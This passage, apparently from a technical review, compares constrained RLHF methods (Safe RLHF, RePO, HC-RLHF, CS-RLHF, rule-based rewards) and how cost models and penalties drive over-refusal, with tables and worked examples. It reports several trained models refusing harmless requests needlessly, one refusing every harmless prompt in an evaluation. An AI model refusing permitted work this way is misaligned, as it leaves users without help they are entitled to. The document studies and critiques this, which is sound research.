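The researchers compared this with a single fixed penalty of 5 on both safe and unsafe prompts. The fixed penalty discouraged refusals of safe prompts much too strongly and encouraged refusals of unsafe ones too weakly. So a poorly chosen constant weight can cause too few refusals as well as too many. Using a different constant for each kind of prompt might have fixed much of this, but the researchers don't report such a run.

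They also trained models with average limits and with relaxed per-example limits. Relaxation lets the model exceed the limit on an individual example for a penalty, which helps when the example is mislabelled or its limit is too strict. The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. The win rate measures how often GPT-5.1 preferred a model's responses over the starting model's on ordinary instructions, corrected for length.

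| Training | Win rate | Refusals of harmful prompts | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 0.0% | 29.9% |
| Average limit, loose | 49.6% | 39.7% | 56.8% |
| Average limit, medium | 44.2% | 70.0% | 88.0% |
| Average limit, strict | 41.2% | 100.0% | 96.4% |
| Per-example limit | 45.0% | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| Per-example limit, slightly relaxed | 46.8% | 73.0% | 76.6% |
| Per-example limit, very relaxed | 49.9% | 21.0% | 45.8% |
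| SafeDPO, largest margin | 15.7% | 74.7% | 78.6% |

When models refused nearly all harmful prompts, the per-example limit lowered the win rate by 5 points and the average limit lowered it by almost 9. The per-example limit also seems more dependable. In another table in the paper, it gives 96% harmless responses, plus or minus 2, compared with 78%, plus or minus 30, for the strict average limit.

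The case for relaxation is weaker. The slightly relaxed model had a higher win rate than the model trained with the medium average limit and refused a few more harmful prompts, so Hounie and colleagues count it as dominating that model. But on a second set of prompts, a cost model rated only 76.6% of its responses harmless, compared with 88.0% for the medium-limit model, so which model is better depends on how harm is measured. The very relaxed model recovered almost all of its ability to follow instructions but lost most of its safety.

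In practice, a limit on "every response" also covers only the responses in the training data, and it may not carry over to new prompts. When the researchers trained on a smaller safety dataset, the per-example limits changed the model's behaviour on the training set but made almost no difference on held-out prompts.

As with RePO, Hounie and colleagues do not report the refusal rate on safe prompts. They limit those refusals in training and plot the probability that the model assigns to them, but they count actual refusals only on harmful prompts. The win rate would fall if the model often refused ordinary instructions, but it would probably not reflect refusals of harmless questions that look dangerous.

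### A pessimistic limit on the average

Chittepu and colleagues keep the average limit and address a different weakness. A model may meet the limit on the responses that a developer happened to sample and exceed it on others. Their method, high-confidence Safe RLHF (HC-RLHF), sets aside some prompts for a final safety test. With n test responses, the model passes if

mean cost + t·SD/√n ≤ d,

where SD is the standard deviation of the responses' costs and t comes from Student's t-distribution. For a 10% chance of error and a large sample, t is about 1.28. If the model fails, the algorithm returns no model at all, and the developer can fall back on an earlier one.

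A model trained to sit exactly at the limit would usually fail this test. HC-RLHF therefore trains against a deliberately pessimistic limit,

mean cost + K·SD ≤ d, with K = 4t/√B + 2t/√n,

where B is the batch size and t depends slightly on the sample size in each term. Chittepu and colleagues chose the factors 4 and 2 by experiment. The table shows how the two margins shrink as the test set grows, in standard deviations of cost. It assumes that B is 128, the number of responses that their four processors handled together.

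| Test responses, n | Margin in the safety test | Margin in training |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| 4,000 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 16,000 | 0.01 | 0.48 |

Quadrupling the test data halves the test margin but hardly changes the training margin, because the batch term dominates the latter. With the 4,000 test prompts used, the training margin is about 25 times as large as the test requires. If costs have a standard deviation of 5, the training margin is 2.5 units and the test margin is 0.1. A developer could reduce the training margin considerably by lowering the factor of 4 or using larger batches.

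The pessimistic limit also discourages offsetting to some extent, because it penalises spread. In the two-prompt case, the mean is −2.5 and the standard deviation is 7.5. With K at 0.5, the mean plus K standard deviations is 1.25, so the model fails a limit of 0. The penalty also reduces the benefit of very low costs. Under the method's update rule, once a response's cost is two standard deviations below the mean, lowering it further gains nothing at this K. This could weaken the incentive to refuse, depending on the spread of costs.

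Under the theorem behind HC-RLHF, the algorithm has at most a 10% chance, or whatever level the developer sets, of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit. The theorem assumes that the mean of the test costs is normally distributed, which is reasonable for thousands of responses. Hoeffding's inequality requires only a known range of costs but gives a wider margin. With 4,000 responses and costs between −20 and 20, that margin would be about 0.7 units, compared with 0.1 for HC-RLHF's t-test at a standard deviation of 5.

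The guarantee applies only to the average cost, so individual responses can still be unsafe. It also holds only if users' prompts resemble the test prompts. Finally, it depends on the cost model's zero point, which is arbitrary here, and shifting it could make a passing model fail.

In 30 trials with a small Qwen model, HC-RLHF never returned a model that exceeded the limit. In single runs on Llama3.2-3B with limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF failed to meet the two strictest.

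The stricter training didn't make the model less helpful. GPT-4o mini rated HC-RLHF's Llama responses more helpful than Safe RLHF's on 55 of 100 prompts and less helpful on 30. For harmlessness, the split was 46 to 29. I would normally expect a safety margin to reduce helpfulness, so the gain probably has another source.

 A likely one is the optimiser, since HC-RLHF used a different policy-gradient method from the one in Dai and colleagues' work.

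### Whether stricter limits mean more refusals

Any model that meets a per-response limit of 0 also meets an average limit of 0. The best reward under the per-response limit therefore can't be higher than under the average limit, and critics can fairly say that stricter limits reduce helpfulness. The same is true of HC-RLHF's pessimistic limit. But the lost helpfulness doesn't have to come from refusals. The table uses the cleaning-products example again, with the same β and starting model.

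| Limit | Full answers | Careful answers | Refusals | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost of 0 | 53.9% | 43.5% | 2.6% | 3.44 |
| Cost of 0 for each response | 0% | 98.2% | 1.8% | 2.93 |
| Average cost of −3.5 | 0.9% | 15.1% | 84.0% | −0.35 |

Under the per-response limit, the model gives careful answers in place of full ones and refuses slightly less often than under the average limit of 0. Removing the unsafe full answers by tightening the average limit would require a limit of about −3.5, at which the model would refuse 84% of the time. This is the best argument for RePO and SafeDPO. Both stop penalising a response once it is safe, so replacing a careful answer with a refusal would not reduce the penalty.

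HC-RLHF can't use this defence in full, because its penalty still applies to safe responses, only less so to the safest.

The argument also depends on the cost model scoring the careful answer below zero. If it gave that answer a cost of 0.2, the per-response limit would leave only the refusal. An average limit could still allow the answer, since one refusal at −4 offsets twenty such answers. Per-response limits are therefore more sensitive to small scoring errors near the limit, and relaxation of the kind Hounie and colleagues use is one way to reduce this sensitivity.

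Training against unsafe responses can also make the model refuse more in general. When Tran and colleagues strengthened SACPO's safety step to fix the weakness on adult content, safety improved but helpfulness often fell. They then gave safety-trained models prompts made of random tokens and found that words that typically begin a refusal had become more likely even in response to these prompts. Subtracting this bias while the model wrote its responses made it more helpful without making it less safe, so some of the refusals were avoidable. Their experiments used an average limit, but there is no obvious reason a per-response limit would prevent the same problem.

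The theorems about average limits don't establish which approach is better, because the two approaches solve different problems. In the table above, the model with an average limit of −3.5 has a much lower average cost than the per-response model, whose average is about −1.05. The two models give nearly the same share of safe responses, but the per-response model is far more helpful. No constant weight on the ordinary cost reproduces the per-response model, since any weight large enough to remove the full answers also favours refusals over careful answers.

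The theorems apply again once the cost is rectified, because the limit is still on an average, now that of max(C, 0). They fail only when the limit is exactly zero, since no model can stay strictly below it, as the RePO researchers point out. If the developer tolerates even a small amount of excess cost, and every prompt has some safe reply, a constant weight on max(C, 0) gives the constrained solution. Rectifying the cost could therefore reduce over-refusal even if adjusting the multiplier adds nothing. Testing this would require training with a constant weight on the rectified cost and counting refusals on benign prompts, and the RePO experiments include neither.

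## The view that the cost signal determines the frontier

Average limits, per-response limits and constant weights all use the cost scores as given. Suppose the cost model gives the careful answer about cleaning products a cost of 1, the same as the full answer, because both name the same chemicals. If we ignore the KL penalty, an average limit of −1 now produces 40% refusals and 60% full answers, where before it produced only careful answers. A constant weight of 1.2 or a per-response limit of 0 also produced only careful answers before, and now produces only refusals.

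Each method still finds the best model according to the scores, and the theorems about limits and constant weights still hold. But anyone who thinks the careful answer is safe would place all three models well inside the frontier. On this view, over-refusal comes mainly from which answers score as harmful and how small the penalty for refusing is, so a better optimiser can do little to reduce it.

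### Whether comparisons push safe answers over the border

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* attributes the problem to how Dai and colleagues train their cost model. When annotators compare two safe responses, they must still mark one as more harmful, and training then raises that response's cost relative to the other's. The safe/unsafe labels are supposed to keep both costs below zero, but the paper argues that the comparisons can outweigh these labels.

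Its example has a very safe response with a fixed cost C₁ of −0.9 and a slightly less safe one with cost C₂. With N comparisons between them and K safety labels, training chooses C₂ to minimise

−N·ln σ(C₂ − C₁) − K·ln σ(−C₂).

The comparisons push C₂ up and the labels push it down. They balance when

N/K = σ(C₂)·(1 + e^(C₂ − C₁)).

C₂ crosses zero at about 1.7 comparisons per label and reaches 0.1 at about two. Five responses to a prompt form ten pairs, or two per response, so the paper concludes that five responses are enough to push a safe one into the unsafe region.

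This count doesn't match the loss Dai and colleagues published. Ten pairs among five responses can't all compare the same two, since each response appears in only four pairs. More importantly, their loss adds a label term for each response in every pair, so a response's label counts as often as the response is compared. N then equals K, and the equation gives C₂ = C₁/2. The less safe response ends up at −0.45, which is still safe. The example also omits comparisons with unsafe responses, which would push C₂ down further.

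The paper's other worked example, with one safe and one unsafe response, has a simpler error. It puts the safe response first in Dai and colleagues' formula, where the more harmful one belongs. The paper therefore reports a loss of about 12, even though the scores are in the right order, and takes this as a sign that training over-penalises safe responses. With the two responses swapped, the loss is about 0.4.

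So the loss function doesn't force safe responses to score above zero, at least when the annotators' rankings agree with their labels. A real cost model could still give them positive scores, because it can't set each response's score separately. If most training responses that mention poison are harmful, a harmless one may get a high score too. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* gives several examples of this. An explanation of how forensic investigators detect poison, which humans labeled safe, gets 0.60 from the Safe RLHF cost model and 0.02 from the paper's own cost model.

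CS-RLHF trains its cost model without comparisons. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model to output a probability of harm, using 2,500 prompts and responses, each labelled safe or unsafe. They deliberately included harmless responses that contain alarming words. Dai and colleagues had also used the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost, and found it much less effective at making the language model harmless than their combined cost model. The two findings may be compatible, because comparisons could help training to reduce harm while a carefully chosen set of labels helps it to avoid penalising harmless answers. Dai and colleagues measured only helpfulness and harmlessness win rates, so their test doesn't show whether the classifier led to fewer needless refusals.

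### Forty-four safe responses out of 466

The most striking evidence against the Safe RLHF cost model comes from 1,000 test examples from its own dataset. For this comparison, CS-RLHF trained its cost model on the training split of the same dataset.

| Cost model | Safe responses scored as safe | Unsafe responses scored as unsafe | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 44 of 466 | 534 of 534 | 57.8% |
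| CS-RLHF | 444 of 466 | 526 of 534 | 97.0% |

Dai and colleagues reported much higher accuracy. Their cost models classified 95.6%, 84.5% and 85.9% of test responses correctly in the three rounds, and a model trained on data from all three rounds reached 85.8%. An accuracy of 85.8% means about 142 mistakes in 1,000, compared with 422 in the table. The two teams must have used different models, data or scoring methods.

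Dai and colleagues' cost model produces unbounded costs, and other researchers have measured averages below −10 with it. *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, however, reports Safe RLHF costs between about 0.6 and 0.84, alongside its own probabilities. The paper may therefore have converted the costs with the σ function, which would move the border between safe and unsafe from 0 to 0.5. A cut-off below 0.5 on the new scale would produce the pattern in the table, with every unsafe response caught and most safe ones rejected.

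A wrong cut-off can't be the whole explanation, because several of the printed examples that people labelled safe score above 0.5, though the examples are hand-picked. The researchers may also have given the cost model text in a different format from the one used in training, which could shift all the scores upwards.

The XSTest results also point to a problem with the scoring. Human reviewers found that the Safe RLHF language model correctly refused 179 of the 200 unsafe questions, but scoring with its cost model gave only 14 correct refusals. Taken at face value, this means the cost model scores most refusals as harmful. Training against it would then discourage refusals, so it could hardly cause over-refusal.

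In the RePO experiments described earlier, the Beaver-v1 cost model rated 90.6% of the Safe RLHF model's responses safe. In the CS-RLHF researchers' test on 1,000 of their own prompts, the Safe RLHF cost model rated only 94 of the Safe RLHF model's responses safe, although human reviewers confirmed that at least 714 were. The prompts differed, and the model versions may have too, but these differences seem unlikely to explain such a large gap.

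The scoring procedure is therefore the most likely cause, but nobody has shown this directly. Someone could test it with little compute by running the released cost models on the same 1,000 examples, in the models' training format and with a cut-off of zero.

Even if Dai and colleagues' accuracy figure is right, it doesn't rule out their cost model as a cause of over-refusal, because they don't separate mistakes on safe responses from mistakes on unsafe ones. If all 142 mistakes were on the 466 safe responses, the cost model would reject 30% of them, which is easily enough to cause needless refusals.

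### Changing the cost model and the penalty separately

CS-RLHF changes both the cost model and the training objective, so its researchers trained models with each combination of the old and new versions. The table shows the share of responses that human evaluators judged safe and the share they judged both safe and helpful. The first test used the researchers' own prompts, and the second used JailbreakBench, a public set of prompts for testing whether models can be led into giving harmful answers.

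| Cost model | Objective | Own prompts: safe | Own prompts: safe and helpful | JailbreakBench: safe | JailbreakBench: safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | adjustable multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF | rectified penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| CS-RLHF | adjustable multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| CS-RLHF | rectified penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% | 85.5% |

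On the researchers' own prompts, the new cost model alone adds 6.4 points to the share of safe and helpful responses, and the new rectified penalty alone adds 3.8. Together they add 31.1, about three times the sum of the separate gains. This counts against the view that the optimiser hardly matters, because with the new cost model, switching from the adjustable multiplier to the rectified penalty adds 24.7 points.

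However, the mixed combinations may not test either change fairly. The new cost model outputs numbers between 0 and 1, while Safe RLHF's multiplier method was designed for costs that can be positive or negative. With a limit of 0, no model could meet the constraint and the multiplier would keep rising, but *Certifiable Safe RLHF* doesn't give the limits for these runs. On JailbreakBench, the separate gains of 15.5 and 17.5 points add up to 33, close to the joint gain of 38.5, so the large interaction may be specific to the first test.

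Neither test much supports the claim about over-refusal. Subtracting the columns gives the share of responses that were safe but unhelpful, which would include refusals and evasive answers. On the researchers' own prompts, the new cost model alone doubled this share, from 4.8% to 9.7%, and the two changes together reduced it to 3.3%. On JailbreakBench, the share fell from 10% to 6.5% with the new cost model alone and to 6% with both changes. Most of the improvement in both tests comes from fewer unsafe responses.

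The helpfulness results also depend on the standards of the researchers' own evaluators. The safety result doesn't, since WildGuard, an outside safety classifier, ranked the four combinations in the same order on JailbreakBench. The labels behind the new cost model treat anything with a possible malicious use as unsafe, whatever the user's purpose. For example, one test prompt asks how citizens in a dystopian plot could smuggle information past surveillance. A reply suggesting secret codes and messages hidden in art has a human label of unsafe and a cost of 0.99. Another prompt asks how a character in a book could realistically pick a basic lock. CS-RLHF's language model answers that nobody can do it without a lockpick and recommends a locksmith, which is safe but doesn't help a novelist much. A developer with a more permissive policy would call that answer evasive, and a cost model trained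 on these labels would encourage more answers like it.

A comparison with SACPO comes closer to testing the frontier, because the two models were about equally safe. Of 1,172 responses from each, 922 of SACPO's and 919 of CS-RLHF's counted as safe. Of these safe responses, 783 (85%) of SACPO's and 827 (90%) of CS-RLHF's were helpful, a modest gain. But SACPO also uses a different optimiser and different training data, so the cost model may not explain the gain.

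### Comparisons may also understate harm

Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, make almost the opposite complaint about comparisons, which is that they show which of two outcomes is worse but not by how much. In robotics, one collision can lead to several more, so a few runs have very high costs. A cost model trained on comparisons tends to underestimate these extreme costs, and therefore the average cost. A policy can then meet the learned limit while exceeding the real one.

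To remedy this, they push unsafe examples further above the border by replacing the usual loss for those examples, −ln σ(C), with −ln σ(C − δ), where δ is a positive number they call the dead zone. Training then keeps raising a cost that is only just above zero. They also add a term that rewards the cost model for spreading out its scores, because nearly equal scores give the policy little information about what to change.

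This is compatible with the claim in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*. A cost model could be both too harsh on harmless answers that contain alarming words and too lenient on the worst answers. But correcting these two errors may have opposite effects on refusals. In the earlier example, a fifth of the prompts were attacks, the language model's answers to them had a cost of 6, and a limit of −1 required it to refuse 58% of harmless questions. If a more accurate cost model raised the cost of those answers to 7, and the language model kept giving them, it would have to refuse 67%.

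Li and colleagues tested their method mainly on simulated robots, where they could measure the true cost. In one task, a robot had to reach a target without hitting obstacles, with a limit of 20 on the true cost. The return measures how well the robot did the task, and the accuracy measures how well the learned cost separated safe runs from unsafe ones.

| Cost signal | Accuracy | Return | True cost |
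|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | – | 23.50 | 20.70 |
| Learned, with dead zone | 87% | 23.41 | 18.50 |
| Learned, standard loss | 85% | 24.26 | 26.97 |
| Learned, binary cost | 83% | 5.78 | 8.20 |

The binary cost signal, from an earlier method that labels each moment safe or unsafe, greatly overestimated the danger. The robot became so cautious that it lost three-quarters of its return while incurring less than half the cost it was allowed. The poor cost signal probably caused this robotic counterpart of over-refusal. The accuracies were only four points apart, which is another reason not to read too much into the 86% that Dai and colleagues reported.

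The dead zone's advantage over the standard loss is harder to interpret because the standard policy has a higher return but also a higher cost. Li and colleagues trained the standard method with stricter limits of 18, 15 and 10 to check whether it could match the dead zone. They found that the stricter limits lowered the true cost but gave a worse trade-off than the dead zone. This is evidence that the dead zone improves the frontier, though it comes from a single robot task.

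Their language-model experiment is much smaller, and they call it preliminary. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the Safe RLHF data and used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. Its win rate was 80.7% for helpfulness, compared with 79.4% for Safe RLHF, and 82.1% for harmlessness, compared with 76.5%. On these figures, the new model dominates Safe RLHF's, but the paper gives no error bars for this experiment. If the evaluation used 1,000 prompts, chance alone would often produce a 1.3-point difference in helpfulness but would be unlikely to produce a 5.6-point difference in harmlessness. Results could also vary between training runs, as they did in Han's experiments.

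The experiment also had only one model for each method, so the results don't show what Safe RLHF would do at a slightly stricter limit. They are consistent with either a small outward shift of the frontier or a lucky run. The experiment didn't include a count of refusals.

### Making a needless refusal expensive

A cost model can make refusals less attractive only by scoring good answers as safer. The developer can also directly lower the score of refusals to harmless requests.

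OpenAI's rule-based rewards are an early example. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), a first attempt with human safety data produced a model that had a perfect safety score but refused every harmless request in the evaluation set. The researchers found that the comparison data contained too few examples of refusals ranked low on harmless prompts, so the reward model had not learned to penalize such refusals. They had to fix the data before continuing.

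Their alternative breaks the desired behaviour into simple statements, such as "the response refuses" or "the response judges the user". A language model estimates the probability φᵢ that each statement is true, and the total reward is

R(x, y) + Σ wᵢφᵢ(x, y),

where R comes from an ordinary reward model trained for helpfulness. The researchers sort prompts by whether the model should answer, refuse briefly, or decline with sympathy, as it should when someone asks about methods of self-harm. They then fit the weights wᵢ so that better responses of each type outscore worse ones. On a harmless prompt, a refusal therefore loses points for being a refusal. The method needed only 518 human-labelled responses, which the researchers used to tune the instructions for the grading model.

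Human evaluators compared three large models:

| Training | Responses without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety data, after the fix | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

No model here dominates another, but a developer could get intermediate results by randomly sending some prompts to the helpfulness-only model and the rest to the human-data model. To match the rule-based model's safety, the developer would have to send 57% of prompts to the human-data model. The mixture would then avoid refusing about 90% of harmless requests, compared with 97% for the rule-based model, so rule-based rewards probably did move the frontier outwards. An automated evaluation on other prompts found a similar advantage of about five points.

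Mu and colleagues also varied the size of the grading model but kept the optimiser and the size of the trained model fixed. The smallest grader judged 44% of the test statements correctly and the largest 94%. As the grader got larger, safety stayed about the same and over-refusals fell. This is probably the clearest evidence that a better signal can reduce over-refusal without reducing safety. The researchers suggest that small graders mostly encourage refusal, and only better ones can teach a model when not to refuse.

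Rule-based rewards still require deciding whether each prompt deserves an answer, which is difficult for a question like the earlier one about the pyrotechnic charge. OpenAI's later training for safe completions scores the response instead, using Yuan and colleagues' product of helpfulness and safety. Suppose the full answer about cleaning products scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.6 for safety, the careful answer 0.8 and 1, and the refusal 0.1 and 1. The products are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.1, so the careful answer scores highest. The safety score stops at 1, so a refusal gains nothing from being safer than the careful answer. But inaccurate safety scores can still favor refusal. If the grader gave both the full answer and the careful answer only 0.05 for safety, their products would be 0.05 and 0.04, below the refusal's 0.1.

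### Penalising "I don't know"

Research on questions that a model can't answer allows a more explicit charge, because each training question comes with a label. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on a mixture of about 70% answerable questions and 30% unanswerable ones, such as mathematics problems with a missing condition. Apart from a point for correct formatting, the rewards were:

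| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", without a correct explanation | −1 | 0.3 |
| "I don't know", with a correct explanation of what is missing | −1 | 1 |

The reward for a correct explanation encourages the model to make its abstentions useful. Liang and colleagues added the penalty of −1 to discourage it from abstaining on questions that have an answer.

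The penalty can change whether a model should answer or abstain. Suppose the model assigns a 30% chance to a question being unanswerable. If the question is answerable, the model has a 10% chance of getting it right, and if it isn't, the model has a 50% chance of explaining why. Answering scores 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 on average. Abstaining scores 0.3 × 0.65, or about 0.20, without the penalty and about −0.51 with it, so the model should abstain in the first case and answer in the second. With the penalty, abstaining scores higher than answering only if the chance that the question is unanswerable is above about 63%, compared with 13% without it.

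Penalizing a model for admitting ignorance on an answerable question has a drawback, because the model then scores better by guessing wrongly. A similar rule for harmful requests could make the model too willing to help when it is unsure whether a request is harmless. The developer would have to weigh the penalty against the damage from a harmful answer.

A penalty on refusals may also have little effect under a strict average limit. In the cleaning-products example, suppose the penalty lowers a refusal's reward by 4 points, from −1 to −5. At a constant weight of 2, the best reply changes from the refusal to the careful answer. But under an average limit of −2, the model has to keep refusing a third of the time, because refusals are still the only replies with a cost below −1. The multiplier rises from 4/3 to 8/3, which cancels the refusal penalty. With the KL penalty at β = 1, refusals fall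 only from 40% to 34%.

Better cost scores avoid this problem. If a more accurate cost model gave the careful answer a cost of −2, the language model could meet the same limit without refusing. A developer who wants to keep the strict limit and the old scores could add a separate limit on needless refusals, as Han did. But in this example, no model could meet both limits if the second allowed refusals on less than a third of prompts.

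### Whether added information settles the dispute

A defender of adjustable multipliers can fairly object that these methods improve the trade-off by adding information. Mu and colleagues supplied a detailed policy and sorted prompts by the kind of response they called for. Liang and colleagues had reference explanations and labels for which questions were answerable. CS-RLHF used newly written examples aimed at the old cost model's observed mistakes. None of this shows that a constant weight does as well as an adjustable one, since a developer could use the same information with either.

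The objection is right about the optimisers, but it barely weakens the case for better signals. Someone who wants fewer needless refusals has no reason, apart from expense, to care whether the improvement comes from new labels or a new update rule. Part of the objection also doesn't apply to the experiment with different grader sizes, which kept the written policy and the optimiser the same and changed only the grader's ability to apply the policy.

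It is less clear how far this carries over to training under a cost limit. Mu and colleagues added their rules to the reward, without a cost limit or multiplier. The CS-RLHF ablation did compare cost models under two constrained objectives, but its results on safe but unhelpful responses were inconsistent. A more direct test would train with each of two cost models twice, once with an adjustable multiplier and once with a well-chosen constant weight, keeping the KL penalty the same. If the better cost model reduced needless refusals by a similar amount in both cases, at the same level of harm, that would be good evidence that the cost signal matters more than the optimiser.

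## How the frontier is measured across cost limits

A convincing comparison of methods needs a curve for each method, drawn through models at several levels of harm, and a measure of helpfulness that drops when a model refuses requests it should answer. Comparing one model from each method can't show which method has the better frontier, unless one model dominates the other by more than chance.

### Training enough models

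Both methods should start from the same model and use the same data, reward model, cost model, optimiser and KL penalty. The choice of model matters a great deal. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, which learned its safety behaviour partly from a separate teacher model. Enlarging that teacher from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters, with the same data and recipe, reduced over-refusals by 48.7% in relative terms and the pass rate on harmful requests by only 3.1%. An effect that large could easily hide any difference between two ways of setting a multiplier.

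The useful cost limits lie between the average cost of a model trained only for helpfulness, where the limit makes no difference, and the average cost of a stock refusal, where almost nothing but refusals will meet the limit. Four or five limits in that range would probably be enough for a first curve, with more where refusals start to rise. The graph should show the harm measured after training rather than the limit, because two models trained under the same limit can differ in harm.

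The fixed-weight baseline needs as many runs as the constrained method, with the weights close together where behaviour changes fastest. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) tests its settings on a safety task with preference weights in steps of 0.2. For two objectives, that gives six settings, including two that put 40% and 60% of the weight on harmlessness, equivalent to a ν of 0.67 and 1.5. In the cleaning-products example with β at 0.1, the model gives mostly careful answers at the lower value and mostly refusals at the higher one, so an evenly spaced grid like this would miss nearly all of the shift between them. The average multiplier in each constrained run is a reasonable first guess at the matching fixed weight.

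Each setting also needs several random seeds. In Han's three constrained runs with identical settings, the harm rate had a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. If that is typical, each method would need about 11 runs at each limit to reduce the 95% margin of error on a difference in harm rate to 2 points. Testing five limits would then take about 55 runs per method, which few academic groups can afford. Fitting a smooth curve through all of a method's runs would take fewer runs, because results at one limit help estimate the harm rate at neighbouring limits.

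Some researchers report this kind of spread. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, compare ways of writing the safe responses used in fine-tuning. On one Qwen model, their method left 28.8% of responses to harmful prompts harmful, plus or minus 1.7 points, and a rival method left 31.0%, plus or minus 2.6. These ranges overlap, so the 2.2-point gap is not a clear win, though a reader might take it for one without the spreads.

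Choosing the best model from a sweep also biases its score upward. If the scores of seven equally good models differ only by noise, the highest will be about 1.35 standard deviations above their true level. For both methods, the researcher should therefore choose weights and checkpoints on one set of prompts and report results on another.

How much computing each method should get depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that an adjustable multiplier saves effort compared with constant weights, both methods should have the same total computing budget, including any runs used to tune the multiplier's starting value and learning rate. If the claim is that constant weights can't reach some combination of helpfulness and harmlessness, the search over constant weights has to continue until a finer grid no longer improves the results.

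### Comparing helpfulness at equal harm

Once there are two curves, the simplest comparison is to pick a level of harm and ask which method is more helpful there. The models will rarely line up exactly. Here are five invented ones:

| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Constant weight 0.5 | 16% | 98% |
| Constant weight 1 | 12% | 96% |
| Constant weight 2 | 4% | 80% |
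| Constant weight 4 | 2% | 70% |
| Adjustable multiplier | 8% | 91% |

No constant weight produces a model that answers 8% of harmful requests, but a developer could reach that rate by sending a random half of the prompts to the model with weight 1 and the rest to the model with weight 2. This mixture would answer 88% of harmless requests. The constrained model answers 3 percentage points more of the harmless requests than the mixture does.

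That still doesn't show a better frontier, because a constant weight between 1 and 2 might also beat the mixture. The other two models put a rough ceiling on how well it could do. A line through the models with weights 0.5 and 1, extended to 8% harm, reaches 94%. If the curve for constant weights bends outwards all the way along, it can't rise above that line. The best constant weight would therefore answer between 88% and 94% of harmless requests at 8% harm, and the constrained model's 91% is in the middle of that range. Another run or two with weights near 1.4 would be far more informative than any further argument about these five. (Theory guarantees the outward bend only for a score that includes the KL penalty, so the ceiling is approximate.)

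Sampling error can easily be larger than the gap between two methods. With 250 harmless prompts, the 95% margin on the difference between 91% and 88% is about 5.4 points, and reducing it to 3 points takes roughly 800 prompts. Testing both methods on the same prompts usually narrows the margin, since some prompts are harder for every model.

Errors in measured harm matter too, most of all under strict limits. Each point of harm is worth 2 points of helpfulness between weights 1 and 2, and 5 points between weights 2 and 4, so a one-point error in harm shifts the comparison by that amount. The strict end of the curve, where over-refusal is worst, therefore needs the most data on harmful prompts.

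### Hypervolume

Researchers often reduce a frontier to a single number, the hypervolume. With two measures, this is the area that a set of models dominates, bounded by a reference point that the researcher chooses to represent a very bad result.

Models A, B and C from the first example of a frontier have helpfulness scores of 90, 75 and 40 and harmlessness scores of 60, 80 and 95. With the reference point at zero on both scores, A dominates a rectangle 60 wide and 90 high, which has an area of 5,400. B adds a rectangle 20 wide and 75 high, with an area of 1,500, and C adds one 15 wide and 40 high, with an area of 600. The hypervolume is the total area, 7,500.

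Suppose a second method produces just one model, with 80 for helpfulness and 90 for harmlessness. Its hypervolume is 7,200, so the first method ranks higher. Nobody would want to release a model with a harmlessness of 50 or a helpfulness of 30, so a researcher could reasonably set the reference point at those values. The first method's area is then 10 × 60 + 20 × 45 + 15 × 10 = 1,650 and the second method's is 40 × 50 = 2,000, which reverses the ranking even though the models are the same.

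*Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025), a study of fairness in machine learning, uses hypervolume for two quantities to be minimized, with a reference point of 1.0 for each. The same reference point would suit over-refusal if the two axes were the share of harmless requests refused and the share of harmful requests answered, since both run from 0 to 1. A model that refuses everything would then add no area. Learned rewards and costs have no natural worst value, so any reference point for them is somewhat arbitrary. A paper that uses them should at least show whether its ranking holds under a few different reference points.

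*Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* notes that a front that dominates another always has the larger hypervolume. A front with the larger hypervolume doesn't necessarily dominate, however. In the example, with the reference point at zero, the first method had the larger area even though the second method's model dominated B. Adding a model can never reduce the area, so a method benefits from having more runs or a lucky outlier.

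Comparing methods by their average scores across a front can be misleading. Suppose one method produces a model that scores 90 for helpfulness and 20 for harmlessness, and another with those scores reversed, so it averages 55 on both measures. A second method produces one model that scores 60 on both measures and another that scores 40 on both, for an average of 50. The first method has better averages, but neither of its models dominates the 60/60 model, which most developers would prefer.

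*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) gives the same warning about its own results, which bear on the dispute over adjustable multipliers. Its method uses hypervolume to guide changes to the weights on several objectives during training. With each of three reinforcement learning algorithms, the method beat the fixed-weight baselines on every objective for at least one initial setting of the weights. This is some evidence that changing weights during training can help, though the settings emphasised accuracy and efficiency, not harmlessness. A win in at least one setting is also more likely to occur by chance than a win in a setting chosen in advance.

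### Three kinds of prompt

A single helpfulness score mixes three kinds of prompts that need separate scores, because a model can do well on one kind and badly on another. Harmful prompts test whether the model helps people do damage. Harmless prompts that look harmful test whether it over-refuses where over-refusal is most likely. Ordinary traffic measures how often the model refuses a typical user.

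XSTest is the usual test of whether models refuse safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. It has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. Röttger and colleagues wrote 25 safe prompts for each of ten types, including words with two meanings, violence in video games, historical events and private details about fictional characters. The unsafe prompts, most of which change only a few words of a safe one, detect models that answer everything.

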